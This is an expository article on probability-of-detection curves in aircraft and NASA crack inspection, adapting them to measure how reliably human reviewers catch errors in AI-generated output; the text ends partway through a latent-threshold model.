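# Probability-of-detection curves as models of how often reviewers catch AI errors

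## What a detection curve is, and why one might be drawn for reviewers

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve gives the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, as a function of the flaw's size. Engineers draw these curves for aircraft, engines and other structures where an unnoticed crack can cause a failure. The curve rises from near zero for cracks too small to find to near one for cracks that inspectors rarely miss. People who review AI output do a roughly similar job, since they check material that is partly sound and partly faulty and find some of the faults. A similar curve might describe how often they catch errors, with some property of the error in place of crack size.

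### Inspecting a part without breaking it

Nondestructive inspection, also called nondestructive evaluation, means examining a part in a way that leaves it fit for use. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) lists fluorescent penetrant and eddy current among the standard methods. For the first, an inspector spreads a dye over the surface, cleans it off, and looks for bright lines where dye has stayed in a crack. For the second, the inspector moves a small coil over the metal and watches for the change in signal that a crack causes. With both methods, someone has to decide whether a faint mark is a crack or a scratch, and inspectors miss some small cracks.

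Aircraft designers who follow an approach called damage tolerance assume a flaw at every critical location of the structure, as *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001) explains. The report is from NTIAC, which was a US defence information centre for nondestructive testing. The safety of the part then depends on somebody finding the crack before it grows long enough to cause a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration has held new airplane types to damage-tolerance rules since 1978, according to its *Airworthiness standards*.

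So the date of the next inspection depends on what the last one could have missed. *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), from the US Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), gives the crack sizes that the center's engineers should assume when they have no better data. The engineers start with the smallest crack that an inspection can reliably detect and work out how long it would take to grow to the critical size, at which the structure could fail. They inspect again before half of that time has passed. If the growth takes 6,000 flight hours (a made-up figure), the next inspection comes within 3,000. A crack just under the detectable size that the inspector missed the first time is larger and easier to find by then, and it still has about half of its growth time left.

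The margin is needed because estimates of crack growth carry uncertainties that neither analysis nor laboratory tests may fully cover. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, therefore calls for a structure that outlasts the planned interval. Civil regulators have reasoned similarly about the first inspection in an airliner's life. FAA (1998) discusses timing it by the growth of a crack from a manufacturing defect that the factory's own checks would probably let through.

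This is why an inspection trial, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), should establish the largest crack that the inspection can miss rather than the smallest it can find. NASA's engineers calculate the life of a part as though it contained the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors may miss, in the worst place and at the worst angle.

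### Reading the curve

Three words cover what can go wrong or right at a single spot. A *hit* is a report of a flaw that is there. A *miss* is a failure to report a flaw that is there. A *false call* is a report of a flaw where there is none. (Silence about a sound spot is the fourth possibility, and the one that inspectors produce most often when flaws are rare.)

Parker and colleagues use a simulated trial to show how hits and misses turn into a curve. Ten inspectors each examine the same 60 flaws, giving 600 results. The results below are grouped into three bands by flaw size, in the example's own units.

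| Flaw size | Flaws | Inspections | Hits | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 15 | 150 | 16 | 11% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 24 | 240 | 176 | 73% |
| Above 0.20 | 21 | 210 | 208 | 99% |
| All sizes | 60 | 600 | 400 | 67% |

That is a crude POD curve with three steps. The smallest flaw anyone found measured 0.043, and one inspector in ten found it. The largest flaw anyone missed was five times that size, at 0.216, and one inspector in ten missed it. Judging these inspectors only by the smallest flaw they can find would make them look much better than they are.

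Engineers first measured an inspection's capability by dividing the number of cracks found by the number present, as in the bottom row of the table. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, and this single figure did not show how detection varied with size, so engineers began grouping cracks into size bands like those in the table. The Department of Defense notes that narrow bands hold too few cracks for a dependable percentage, while wide bands combine cracks that differ considerably. Analysts now assume that the probability of detection rises smoothly with crack size, and they fit a curve to all the hits and misses at once.

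Engineers use three crack sizes to summarize the fitted curve. Inspectors find cracks of size *a50* half the time; in the simulated trial, a50 would be around 0.10. They find cracks of size *a90* 90% of the time. The third size, *a90/95*, adds a margin to a90 because any trial uses a finite set of cracks, and another set would have given a somewhat different estimate. The best single estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, which is risky for aircraft. Engineers therefore report a larger size, chosen so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95 out of 100 similar trials.

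Here are three of the Air Force's entries for manual eddy current inspection of aluminium, given as crack lengths in inches (0.100 inch is about 2.5 millimetres).

| Where and how | a50 | a90 | a90/95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat surface | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Flat surface, with a straight edge to guide the probe | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Tightly curved surface | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A task group set these values by consensus from earlier studies, industry practice and its members' experience, so no row is one measured curve. They still show why the upper end of the curve matters. Inspectors have an even chance of detecting a 0.100-inch crack on both the flat surface and the tightly curved one. But the engineer who schedules the next inspection has to start from a crack of a quarter of an inch on the flat surface and half an inch on the curved one, and the longer crack leaves less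 time. AFLCMC prescribes a90/95 for this calculation and gives the other two values for reference.

A POD curve does not show false calls, so an inspector who reported a crack at every spot would have a POD of one at every crack size and still be useless. NTIAC describes the trade-off for instruments. Lowering the signal level that counts as a flaw turns smaller flaws into hits, but it also turns more harmless noise into false calls. For the same reason, the ideal curve is a step that stays at zero for every mark too small to matter and jumps to one at the critical size. Real curves slope, and how gently they slope is a fair measure of how far an inspection falls short of that ideal.

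### Putting errors in the place of cracks

The same terms apply to a reviewer who checks an AI system's output, such as a drafted message to a customer or patient, a piece of code, or a report. A hit is an error that the reviewer reports, a miss is an error that the reviewer lets through, and a false call is an objection to something that was right. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds.

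The horizontal axis, flaw size, has no obvious counterpart for AI errors, which have no length in inches. The Department of Defense allows "size" to be a feature other than length, such as chemical composition. But people must be able to define the feature explicitly and measure it unambiguously, and two flaws with the same measure should produce a similar response from the inspection. Any measure of AI errors has to meet the same condition. This is already difficult for corrosion, because no single dimension of a corroded patch determines how well an instrument will respond, and errors in prose or code look more like corrosion than like cracks.

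There are two natural candidates. *Severity* is how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. *Salience* is how visible an error is to a reviewer with the material at hand. Salience depends on this material because a reviewer may easily see that a figure is wrong with the source document open but be unable to tell without it.

A longer crack is closer to breaking the part and, other things being equal, easier to find, so crack length can indicate both severity and ease of detection. With AI errors, the more serious ones may not be easier to find. Suppose an AI system drafts a message that tells a patient to take a drug daily when the prescription says weekly. The sentence is fluent, names the right drug, and is wrong by one ordinary word. A reviewer who does not check the prescription would see nothing wrong, and the patient could take seven times the intended dose. Suppose the same draft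 also misspells the patient's surname in the greeting. Almost any reviewer would notice that at once, but it would do almost no harm if the message were sent.

Which variable to put on the axis depends on what the curve is for. A hospital or a software company would want severity, because it needs to know how bad an error can be and still get through. That is the closest match to the largest crack an inspection can miss. But a curve over severity will rise only if severe errors also tend to be the visible ones, and the dosing example gives some reason to doubt that. Salience is more likely to produce a rising curve, but somebody has to grade the salience of each error before the reviewers start work, because a grade influenced by which errors they missed would merely repeat the result.

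The Air Force can tolerate a missed crack because an inspector will return before it becomes dangerous, and by then the crack will have grown and be easier to find. A message that has been sent usually gets no second inspection, though code may get one from tests or a later reader. A reviewer curve would therefore be used less to schedule the next inspection than to estimate what errors are getting through now and to help decide which work needs a second reviewer.

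### Why a single catch rate is not enough

Giving reviewers a set of known errors and reporting the percentage they find would be simpler, but it has the same problem that engineers ran into with cracks. A small calculation shows how large that problem can be. All reviewer figures from here on are invented for illustration.

Errors can be sorted by salience into subtle, clear and blatant. If reviewers catch 30% of the subtle errors, 60% of the clear ones and 90% of the blatant ones, those rates form a POD curve with three steps. In this example, the curve stays fixed when the AI system changes so that a larger share of its errors is subtle.

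| Kind of error | Catch rate | Share of errors, older system | Contribution to overall rate | Share of errors, newer system | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 30% | 70% | 21.0% | 85% | 25.5% |
| Clear | 60% | 25% | 15.0% | 13% | 7.8% |
| Blatant | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 2% | 1.8% |
| All errors | | 100% | **40.5%** | 100% | **35.1%** |

The overall catch rate falls from 40.5% to 35.1%, although no reviewer has changed. A manager who saw only the two totals might well conclude that the reviewers had become careless and send them for training.

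The overall catch rate can also fall while fewer errors get past reviewers. Suppose the older system made 1,000 errors in a month and the newer one makes 500 in the same amount of work. If reviewers miss 595 of the older system's errors and about 325 of the newer one's, the catch rate falls by more than five points, but the number of errors that get through falls by nearly half.

A rising total is also weak evidence that reviewers have improved. Reviewers who catch 25% of subtle errors, 55% of clear ones and 85% of blatant ones are five points worse at every kind than the original reviewers. But if 40% of the errors in their batch are subtle, 40% clear and 20% blatant, they catch 49% overall, which is higher than both totals in the table. With the original reviewers, whoever assembles the test set could produce any total from 30% to 90% by choosing which errors to include.

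The same thing happens in the simulated inspection trial, where nobody chose the numbers to make this point. Without the 21 largest flaws, the share found drops from 400 in 600 (67%) to 192 in 390 (49%), even though the inspectors and their decisions about the other 39 flaws are unchanged.

Separate catch rates for each kind of error avoid this problem, provided that the kinds are narrow enough for the errors within each to be about equally hard to find. Anyone with these rates can weight them by the mix of errors a new system produces to get the expected overall catch rate. This assumes that reviewers still catch 30%, 60% and 90% when the mix changes. A reviewer who seldom sees a blatant error may stop looking as hard, which would shift the curve itself.

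## The military handbook method, step by step

Engineers usually measure a POD curve by the method in MIL-HDBK-1823A, a handbook the US Department of Defense issued in April 2009. The handbook is guidance only, so a contractor does not have to comply with it even if a contract cites it as a requirement. A working group from the US Air Force, the University of Dayton and several engine makers wrote the first version in the mid-1980s, according to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a page by the handbook's main author, Charles Annis. Engineers used the draft for more than a decade before the Air Force officially published it in 1999.

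The 2009 edition was still the usual reference in the 2020s. Parker and colleagues call it the industry standard of practice in their guidebook. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), from the standards body ASTM International, uses the same analysis for inspections with a yes-or-no result.

### Setting up the trial

A trial starts with a written definition of the inspection system, which consists of the instrument or chemicals, their settings, the procedure and the people. The engineers in charge then list whatever may affect detection but will vary in ordinary work, such as the probe, how the part was cleaned, and the inspector. They use that list to choose the test conditions, and inspectors examine every specimen under each one. According to the Department of Defense, the inspector matters more than any other factor in many applications, so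 a trial that uses only the inspector known to be the best is unacceptable. The organizers should choose inspectors at random from everyone eligible for the job.

The resulting curve applies only to that system. If the engineers later change a setting, they need another trial to measure the effect. For someone reviewing AI output, the system would include the source documents on the screen, the checklist and the time allowed, and a curve from one arrangement might not apply to another.

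The engineers also have to decide what "size" means, and the Department of Defense prefers a measured quantity to an inferred one. A designer may care most about a crack's depth, but if the laboratory measured length, the curve should be plotted against length and any conversion to depth should come afterwards. Otherwise the uncertainty of the conversion gets mixed with the uncertainty of detection.

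The next step is to prepare the specimens, which are pieces of metal with cracks of known size. They should match the real parts in shape, material and surface finish. The cracks should resemble the ones that form in service, because unrepresentative cracks can make a trial "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Notches are not good enough for judging how an instrument responds to real fatigue cracks, although laboratories can cut a notch more easily than they can grow a fatigue crack by loading the metal repeatedly.

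The handbook's minimum is 60 flawed sites for hit/miss results, or 40 if the instrument gives a signal whose strength varies with the flaw. With 120 inspection opportunities, the hit/miss curve is noticeably more precise. A trial should also have at least three times as many sound sites as flawed ones, so a trial with 60 cracks needs at least 180 sound sites. One specimen can hold several sites, as long as knowing what is at one does not help the inspector judge another.

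The sound sites discourage guessing and let the analyst estimate how often inspectors make false calls. If the engineers need a false-call rate below 1%, the trial should include at least 100 sound sites, and for a rate below 0.1% it should include at least 1,000. These minimums are low, because an inspector who makes false calls at exactly 1% of sound sites would still have a 37% chance of making none at 100 sites.

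In the 1980s, engineers agreed to spread crack sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives many small cracks and few large ones. The 2009 handbook recommends even spacing on an ordinary scale instead, because this gives a more precise a90. Cracks that everybody finds or everybody misses add little information. Trials nevertheless tend to include too many large cracks, because small ones are difficult to make to order. (Planted errors in text may well have the same problem, since an obvious error is easier to write than a subtle one.)

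The inspection should be as ordinary as possible. Production inspectors work at their usual site with their usual procedure, and a monitor checks that they follow the plan. The inspectors should not be familiar with the specimens. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) adds several precautions. The organizers should give each inspector the specimens in a different random order and label them with numbers that give no clue about the flaws. They should also keep track of time, because an inspector with unlimited time may spend longer on each specimen than anyone would in the field and so find more flaws.

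### From records to a curve

Penetrant inspection normally produces hit/miss data, a record of whether the inspector reported each flaw. Eddy current and ultrasonic instruments can produce signal-response data, a number for each flaw, such as a voltage, that tends to grow with flaw size. Engineers write the flaw size as *a* and the signal as *â* ("a-hat"). ASTM covers signal-response data in a companion document, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data*. People who review text or code normally produce hit/miss data, unless they also rate how suspicious each passage looks.

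To fit a curve to hits and misses, an analyst needs a formula that turns crack size into a probability. A common choice is:

POD(a) = F((ln a − μ)/σ)

Here ln a is the natural logarithm of the crack size, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets the curve's position because it is the logarithm of a50. The parameter σ sets how gradually the curve rises, and a very small σ gives an almost vertical step. In the *logit* form, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the *probit* form, F(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

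Suppose a50 is 1 mm, σ is 0.4, and the curve has the logit form. Then μ is ln 1, which is 0. For a 2 mm crack, ln 2 is 0.693, and dividing by 0.4 gives 1.73. F(1.73) is 0.85, so inspectors find 85% of 2 mm cracks. The same steps in reverse give a90. F(z) equals 0.9 when z is 2.197, so ln a90 is 0.4 × 2.197 = 0.879, and a90 is about 2.4 mm.

The two forms need different values of σ to describe the same data. Putting 0.4 into the probit formula would give an a90 of only 1.7 mm. A probit curve with an a50 of 1 mm and an a90 of 2.4 mm needs a σ of about 0.69, and gives 0.84 for a 2 mm crack, almost the same as the logit curve. But for a 5 mm crack, the logit curve implies a miss rate of 1.8% and the probit curve 0.9%. A trial with 60 cracks is too small to distinguish those rates, so the far end of a fitted curve depends heavily on which formula the analyst picked. That would matter for reviewers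 if the errors of most concern were also rare and lay at that end.

Signal-response data give the same curve through a different calculation. Suppose the signal is normally distributed with mean β₀ + β₁ ln a and standard deviation τ, and counts as a hit when it exceeds a threshold t. The chance of a hit is then a probit curve with μ = (t − β₀)/β₁ and σ = τ/β₁, so the curve is steep when the signal grows quickly with crack size and scatters little. Signal-response data require fewer cracks than hit/miss data because each recorded signal also shows how far it was from the threshold. Signals too weak to distinguish from noise, or too strong for the instrument to record, need separate treatment.

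#### Choosing the best curve

For hit/miss data, analysts choose μ and σ by *maximum likelihood*. A curve's likelihood is the probability of getting the trial's exact results if that curve were the true one. For example, a trial might produce a miss at 0.5 mm, a hit at 1 mm and a hit at 2 mm. On the curve above, the probabilities of these results are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.36. On a curve with the same σ and an a50 of 2 mm, they are 0.97, 0.15 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.07. The results are about five times as probable on the first curve, so it is the better candidate. Software repeats this comparison to find the values of μ and σ with the highest likelihood.

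The search cannot settle on a curve from three results like these, because a vertical step anywhere between 0.5 and 1 mm gives them a probability of one, and no gradual curve can do better. The same happens in a full-sized trial if every hit is on a larger crack than every miss. ASTM therefore accepts an analysis only if the search converges and the curve adequately represents the data. Parker and colleagues relay the advice that, to avoid this problem, about half of the flaws should lie between the smallest hit and the largest miss, and 30% to 50% of the results should be misses.

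#### Adding the margin

The best-fitting curve gives a50 and a90. To get a90/95, the analyst also has to find the other curves that could plausibly have produced the same results. The method the Department of Defense favours for hit/miss data keeps every pair of μ and σ whose likelihood is not too far below the maximum, with a cut-off from standard statistical theory. At each crack size, the lowest POD among the curves kept is the lower confidence bound. The size at which this bound reaches 0.9 is a90/95.

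An older method, the Wald method, assumes that errors in the estimates follow a bell curve. It is less accurate for hits and misses but simple enough to show roughly how large the margin is. Suppose the 1 mm curve above is true and a trial has 60 cracks spaced evenly from 0.25 mm, which inspectors find 3% of the time, to 4 mm, which they find 97% of the time. The true a90 is 2.4 mm, but the Wald method puts a90/95 at about 4.1 mm, slightly larger than any crack in the trial. With 120 cracks, a90/95 falls to about 3.3 mm. A small trial can therefore make an inspection look much worse than it is.

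The final report should let an outsider check all this. It includes a description of the system, the trial design, every individual result, the fitted curve with its bounds, plots that justify the choice of formula, and the estimated false-call rate for each set of conditions.

### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

An older way to show that an inspector can find flaws of a given size needs no curve. The inspector examines 29 flaws of the same nominal size, mixed with sound specimens, and has to find all 29. An inspector with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would pass only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047), and a worse inspector would pass less often. The test uses 29 flaws because that is the smallest number that keeps this chance below 5%. With 28 flaws, it would be 5.2%.

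An inspector who misses one flaw can continue to 46 flaws and pass with 45 hits (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*). For an inspector with a POD of 90%, the chance of at least 45 hits in 46 is also just under 5%. NASA commonly uses this test, the *point estimate method*, to approve individual inspectors. For inspections that give a signal, NASA also has guidance on demonstrations with fewer than 29 flaws.

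A pass is good evidence that the POD at the tested flaw size is above 90%. It does not give the POD at any other size, or show whether the inspector finds 91% or 99% of flaws at that size. A failure is much weaker evidence that the POD is below 90%, because the test was designed to keep weak inspectors out and also fails many good ones. An inspector who finds 95% of such flaws in the long run will fail the 29-flaw test 77% of the time, and one who finds 99% will fail it 25% of the time.

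A software team could give a reviewer 29 planted errors and require a perfect score. But the calculation holds only if the errors are equally hard to find, and even a perfect score would not show which kinds of error the reviewer is likely to miss in real work.

### What the fitted curve assumes

The formula describes each crack with a single size variable, so two cracks of the same length get the same POD even if one is open and the other is tightly closed. Engineers reduce this problem by making specimens that resemble one another and the parts in service. ASTM also allows a model with several predictors if the analyst can justify it, so a curve for reviewers could in principle use both severity and salience. In either case, sizes must be recorded accurately, because the software treats every recorded size as the true one.

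The curve can only rise as flaws get larger. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* describes an exception in penetrant inspection: a very large flaw may expel the dye during development and so fail to show up. ASTM also cautions that an inspector who can detect one size with a given probability may still miss a larger flaw. This problem is minor for cracks but serious for a curve over the severity of AI errors, as the message with the wrong dose suggests.

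The likelihood calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate results, which is correct only if, once the flaw sizes are known, the result at one site provides no information about the result at another. Inspecting the same crack several times breaks this condition, and so does any pattern in the flaws that an inspector can guess. Reviewers of text may well break it too, because someone who finds one wrong figure in a report is likely to check the next figure more carefully.

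Finally, both the logit and the probit curve run from 0 to 1, which implies that inspections never miss a large enough crack and never produce a hit for a small enough one. Real inspections can break this assumption at either end.

### Adding a floor and a ceiling

A curve has a *floor* above zero if inspectors report some spots regardless of what is there. An inspector who reports 5% of all spots at random will "find" 5% of the cracks too small to detect. A curve has a *ceiling* below one if inspectors miss some cracks for reasons unrelated to size, such as skipping a panel or writing the result in the wrong row of the form.

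Write L for the floor and U for the ceiling. The formula becomes:

POD(a) = L + (U − L) × F((ln a − μ)/σ)

If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, this is the original curve. With other values, μ still marks the midpoint of the rise, but inspectors find cracks of that size half the time only if L and U sum to 1. The table keeps the worked example's μ and σ, sets the floor to 0, and lowers the ceiling.

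| Ceiling | a90 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.4 mm |
| 0.95 | 3.2 mm |
| 0.92 | 4.6 mm |
| 0.91 | 6.0 mm |
| 0.90 or lower | does not exist |

Missing 5% of cracks at random raises a90 by about a third, and missing 9% raises it to two and a half times its original value. At a ceiling of 0.90, the curve approaches 90% without reaching it, and at a lower ceiling it levels off below 90%. In both cases, no crack is large enough for inspectors to find it 90% of the time, so neither a90 nor a90/95 exists.

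An analyst who fits the ordinary curve to such data may still get an a90. The formula can represent random misses of large cracks only as a more gradual rise, so the fitted curve flattens and crosses 90% at some large size. Statistical Engineering warns that the handbook's software may produce an answer even when the data break its requirements, and that the answer will be wrong. The handbook has an appendix on curves that level off, but its standard software assumes that the curve runs from 0 to 1. An advanced version can estimate a floor or a ceiling.

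The ceiling may matter more for reviewers than for inspectors. A reviewer who never opens the source document, or who skims the last page, will miss some errors however severe they are. If that happens with more than one error in ten, the reviewer won't catch 90% of errors at any severity. The useful result of the trial would then be the height of the ceiling, which a report that gave only a90 would omit.

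### NASA's re-examination of its standard flaw sizes

NASA publishes a table of standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods, and its engineers use these sizes in most of its human spaceflight designs. The table is meant to spare inspectors from demonstrating their own POD, because most trained and certified inspectors should be able to find flaws of those sizes. According to NASA, one of its teams, led by William Prosser, was testing a new POD method when it found inconsistencies it could not explain. The team had to go back to 1973 to find out where the sizes came from.

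That year C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, a contractor on the Space Shuttle, analysed inspections of 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium panels. Five to seven inspectors from three facilities examined the cracks with each of four methods: radiography, penetrant, ultrasonic and eddy current. For each method, Bishop estimated every inspector's a90/95, then used the spread of those values to estimate the crack size at which 95% of all inspectors would meet the 90/95 requirement. Parker and colleagues call the study pioneering and credit it with the first known attempt at such an estimate, but they also found problems at nearly every stage.

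#### The cracks

The panel makers chemically etched the cracks before the inspections, removing about 0.002 inch of metal from three-quarters of them and less from the others. Many of the heavily etched cracks were then visible to the naked eye up close. Inspectors normally etch a part before applying penetrant, but NASA does not require etching before radiography or eddy current inspection. Etching seems to improve detection by those methods too, so the 1973 results probably overstate how well those methods detect cracks. The makers also grew the cracks in different ways, some of which left them more open and therefore easier to find.

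Every panel had cracks and the study did not estimate false calls, so an inspector who reported cracks freely would have looked excellent.

Bishop used the same cracks for all four methods, which kept the trial simple but suited none of them well. For radiography, the set had too many small cracks and too few deep ones near the size of interest. For the other three, it had too many large cracks that almost everyone found.

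#### The analysis

Bishop's method resembled the test with 29 hits in 29 trials, except that each group contained cracks of different sizes. He sorted the cracks by size, took the longest run with few enough misses to pass, and gave the inspector credit for the smallest crack in that run. One eddy current inspector's group had cracks from 0.017 to 0.178 inch deep. The large cracks made the test easy to pass, and the inspector got credit for the 0.017-inch crack.

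In the worked example, a group has one crack of 1 mm, which the inspector finds half the time, and 28 cracks of 10 mm, which the inspector finds 99.7% of the time. The chance of finding all 29 is about 46%, so in nearly half of such trials the inspector would get credit for a 90% POD at 1 mm, when the true figure is 50%. If all 29 cracks were the same size, the risk of wrongly crediting an inspector with a 90% POD would be below 5%.

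Bishop extrapolated for inspectors who had too few hits to pass at any size. He did this in 9 of 24 individual analyses, including 6 of the 7 for radiography, and did not fully explain how. Grouping was common at the time. Researchers started to replace it with fitted curves in the early 1980s, but the survey found no earlier reanalysis of Bishop's data.

Parker and colleagues fitted probit curves to each inspector's original hits and misses, as the 2009 handbook describes. The table compares the crack sizes at which 95% of inspectors should meet the 90/95 requirement. The last column gives the share of inspectors who would meet that requirement at the sizes in NASA's 2019 standard. Where there are two shares, the first is for cracks twice as long as they are deep and the second is for cracks ten times as long as they are deep.

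| Method | How size is measured | 1973 result | Refitted result | Inspectors who meet 90/95 at NASA's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | Depth as a share of thickness | 70% | 83% | 50% |
| Penetrant | Crack area, square inches | 0.0096 | 0.0087 | 95%, 51% |
| Ultrasonic | Crack area, square inches | 0.0071 | 0.0185 | 42%, 45% |
| Eddy current | Crack depth, inches | 0.038 | 0.057 | 85%, 17% |

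For three of the methods, the original size was too small. NASA's penetrant size for short, deep cracks is about right only because Bishop made a mistake with a square root that happened to cancel most of the bias in his method. Without the mistake, his method would have given 0.0040 square inches, less than half the refitted value.

The refitted sizes are uncertain too. Parker and colleagues left out one penetrant inspector and one eddy current inspector whose a90/95 values were far larger than the others'. They based this on engineering judgement rather than evidence that the records were wrong, and keeping the two inspectors would have made the sizes even larger. With so few inspectors, the formula for covering 95% of them also adds a wide margin, which may partly explain the low shares in the last column. The data are also half a century old. Ultrasonic equipment in particular has improved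 since then, but the survey found no comparable study to show what difference that makes.

Many of the other sizes in NASA's table could not be traced to a trial, and some rested on engineering judgement. The survey found no known failure attributable to the standard sizes. Even so, at several sizes where engineers believed 95% of inspectors could meet the requirement, half or more might fall short.

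#### The new guidance

The guidebook from this work is NASA's first written method for setting standard flaw sizes. It led to a new rule, which Parker and colleagues quote in the 2023 paper. The rule requires a study to follow the 2009 handbook, use at least 10 inspectors who represent a defined population, and report each inspector's a90/95 and false-call rate. The false-call rate should preferably be 1% or lower. The standard flaw size is the size at which 90% of inspectors should meet the 90/95 requirement, down from Bishop's 95%.

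The next edition of NASA's standard was expected to adopt this rule, and that edition, *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components*, came out in August 2023. The guidance allows smaller trials than Bishop's. A hit/miss study needs about 60 flaws, or 90 if the engineers know less about the method beforehand, as long as the sizes are well spread over the range where hits turn into misses. Making and measuring flaws is expensive, while adding an inspector costs relatively little. The same may be true of a trial of reviewers, where somebody has to write and grade each planted error before the first reviewer starts.

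## How much inspectors and flaws differ

The handbook's formula gives every crack of the same size the same chance of detection, whoever inspects it. Testing that assumption requires many people to inspect each crack, which most trials don't do. The US Air Force funded a trial of this kind in the 1970s. Statisticians have since built models that separate how hard a crack is to find from how skilled the inspector is, and these models change the estimate of how much a second inspector, or a second reviewer, helps.

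### Have Cracks Will Travel

Lockheed-Georgia, an aircraft maker, ran the programme from 1974 to 1978, according to *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*. Engineers nicknamed it "Have Cracks Will Travel" because the company took the cracks to the inspectors. W. H. Lewis and colleagues reported the results in 1978. Berens and Hovey described and reanalysed the data for the Air Force in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (1981).

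Lockheed's staff took sections of retired aircraft and other fatigue-damaged specimens to Air Force bases and depots, where technicians inspected them with the standard equipment and procedures of the time. The staff then destroyed the specimens to find and measure the cracks. The study recorded about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Technicians examined each crack by two or three methods, and as many as 107 people examined the same crack.

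Bishop's 1973 study used cracks grown and etched in a laboratory. The Air Force programme came much closer to ordinary work, but the right answers were not known until the end. A comparable trial of reviewers would use errors an AI system had actually made rather than planted ones, and experts would establish the truth afterwards.

Berens and Hovey divided the data into 13 sets by structure and method, and chose three to represent typical performance. All three cover cracks around countersunk fasteners in wing structures. The a90 values below are theirs, and the a50 values follow from the same fitted curves.

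| Method and structure | a50 | a90 |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy current, wing assembly A | 5.5 mm | 20.1 mm |
| Ultrasonic, wing assembly A | 8.7 mm | 29.6 mm |
| Eddy current, wing segments B | 2.1 mm | 25.4 mm |

These cracks are long compared with the a90 of about 4 to 6 mm that the Air Force's 2018 table gives for manual eddy current inspection of aluminium. However, the table's values are a consensus for simpler locations, not measurements around fasteners. AFGROW cites the programme as evidence that inspections needed to become more reliable.

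In the wing segments, technicians had a 50% chance of finding a 2.1 mm crack, the best result of the three, but the curve then rose so slowly that their chance reached 90% only at 25.4 mm.

The upper ends of these curves are uncertain, however. Every crack in assembly A was shorter than 26 mm, and about nine in ten were shorter than 12 mm. The ultrasonic a90 is longer than any crack inspected, so it depends on the shape of the formula as much as on the data.

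#### Cracks of equal length

Many people had inspected each crack in the Air Force data, so Berens and Hovey could calculate the share of inspections that found it. Many pairs of cracks had nearly the same length but clearly different shares, which suggests that each crack had its own chance of being found. Earlier analysts had assumed that this chance was the same for all cracks of equal length.

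Each point on a POD curve is an average over flaws of the same size. Berens and Hovey give an example with five equally common types of crack, all of one length, which inspectors find 65%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time. The POD at that length is the average, 80%, which is valid for a crack picked at random but matches the detection rate of only one of the five types.

Most trials cannot reveal this spread. Suppose each crack in a trial gets one inspection, and inspectors find half of the 5 mm cracks. Every 5 mm crack might have a 50% chance of detection, or half might be obvious and the other half invisible. Both would produce the same mix of hits and misses, and only repeated inspections of the same cracks can distinguish the two possibilities.

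#### An unstable summary

Berens and Hovey also used the fitted curves to simulate new trials, in which each of 400 cracks was inspected once, and calculated a90/95 for each trial. For the wing-segment curve, the true a90 was 25.4 mm. When they estimated the curve by regression on grouped results, half of the a90/95 values were above 71 mm and a tenth were above 380 mm. a90/95 should exceed the true a90 to give a margin of safety, but that margin should not vary so much between trials.

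Because the curve slopes gently, a small error in the estimated probability produces a large change in the corresponding crack size.

The choice of method also made a large difference. In simulations with longer cracks and a true a90 of 20.1 mm, the middle half of results ran from 21 to 25 mm with maximum likelihood, and from 47 to 100 mm with a method that, like Bishop's, pooled cracks of different sizes. However, the upper bound from maximum likelihood fell below the true value too often. Berens and Hovey concluded that single-number summaries of this kind were of limited practical use, but the Air Force kept a90/95.

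### Separating the flaw from the inspector

The share of people who find a crack shows how hard it is to find, but not how much the people differ. Measuring those differences requires a model with a separate term for each source of variation. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to data from a trial in which five people looked for cracks in X-ray images of a weld.

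Both the weld and the cracks were simulated, because making more than a hundred real cracks at random places in a weld would have been very expensive. A program called XRSIM calculated what a radiograph would show for 105 cracks of varying depth, width, orientation and position. In one check against real film, its predictions matched the measurements to within about 2%. Each image had between zero and three cracks. The five inspectors viewed the whole set twice, about a week apart, on the same computer and in a new random order each time, which produced 1,050 hits and misses.

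A modern X-ray detector records about 65,000 levels of grey, but the monitor could show only 256, so someone had to choose which part of the range to display. A setting that suited the thin part of the weld hid cracks in the thick part. In the first attempt, inspectors chose their own settings and missed far more cracks, so the researchers had to fix the settings and repeat the viewings. They also built a mask that moved across the image and made the inspector examine it region by region, because people's eyes tend to jump between striking features and skip other areas.

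#### The threshold model

The model starts from an imaginary quantity, the crack depth that an inspector would only just detect on a particular viewing. If the real crack is at least that deep, the result is a hit. Nobody can observe this threshold directly, which is why statisticians call it *latent*, but the pattern of hits and misses shows how it varies. For crack *i*, inspector *j* and viewing *k*, the threshold is:

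Y = μ + τᵢ + δⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

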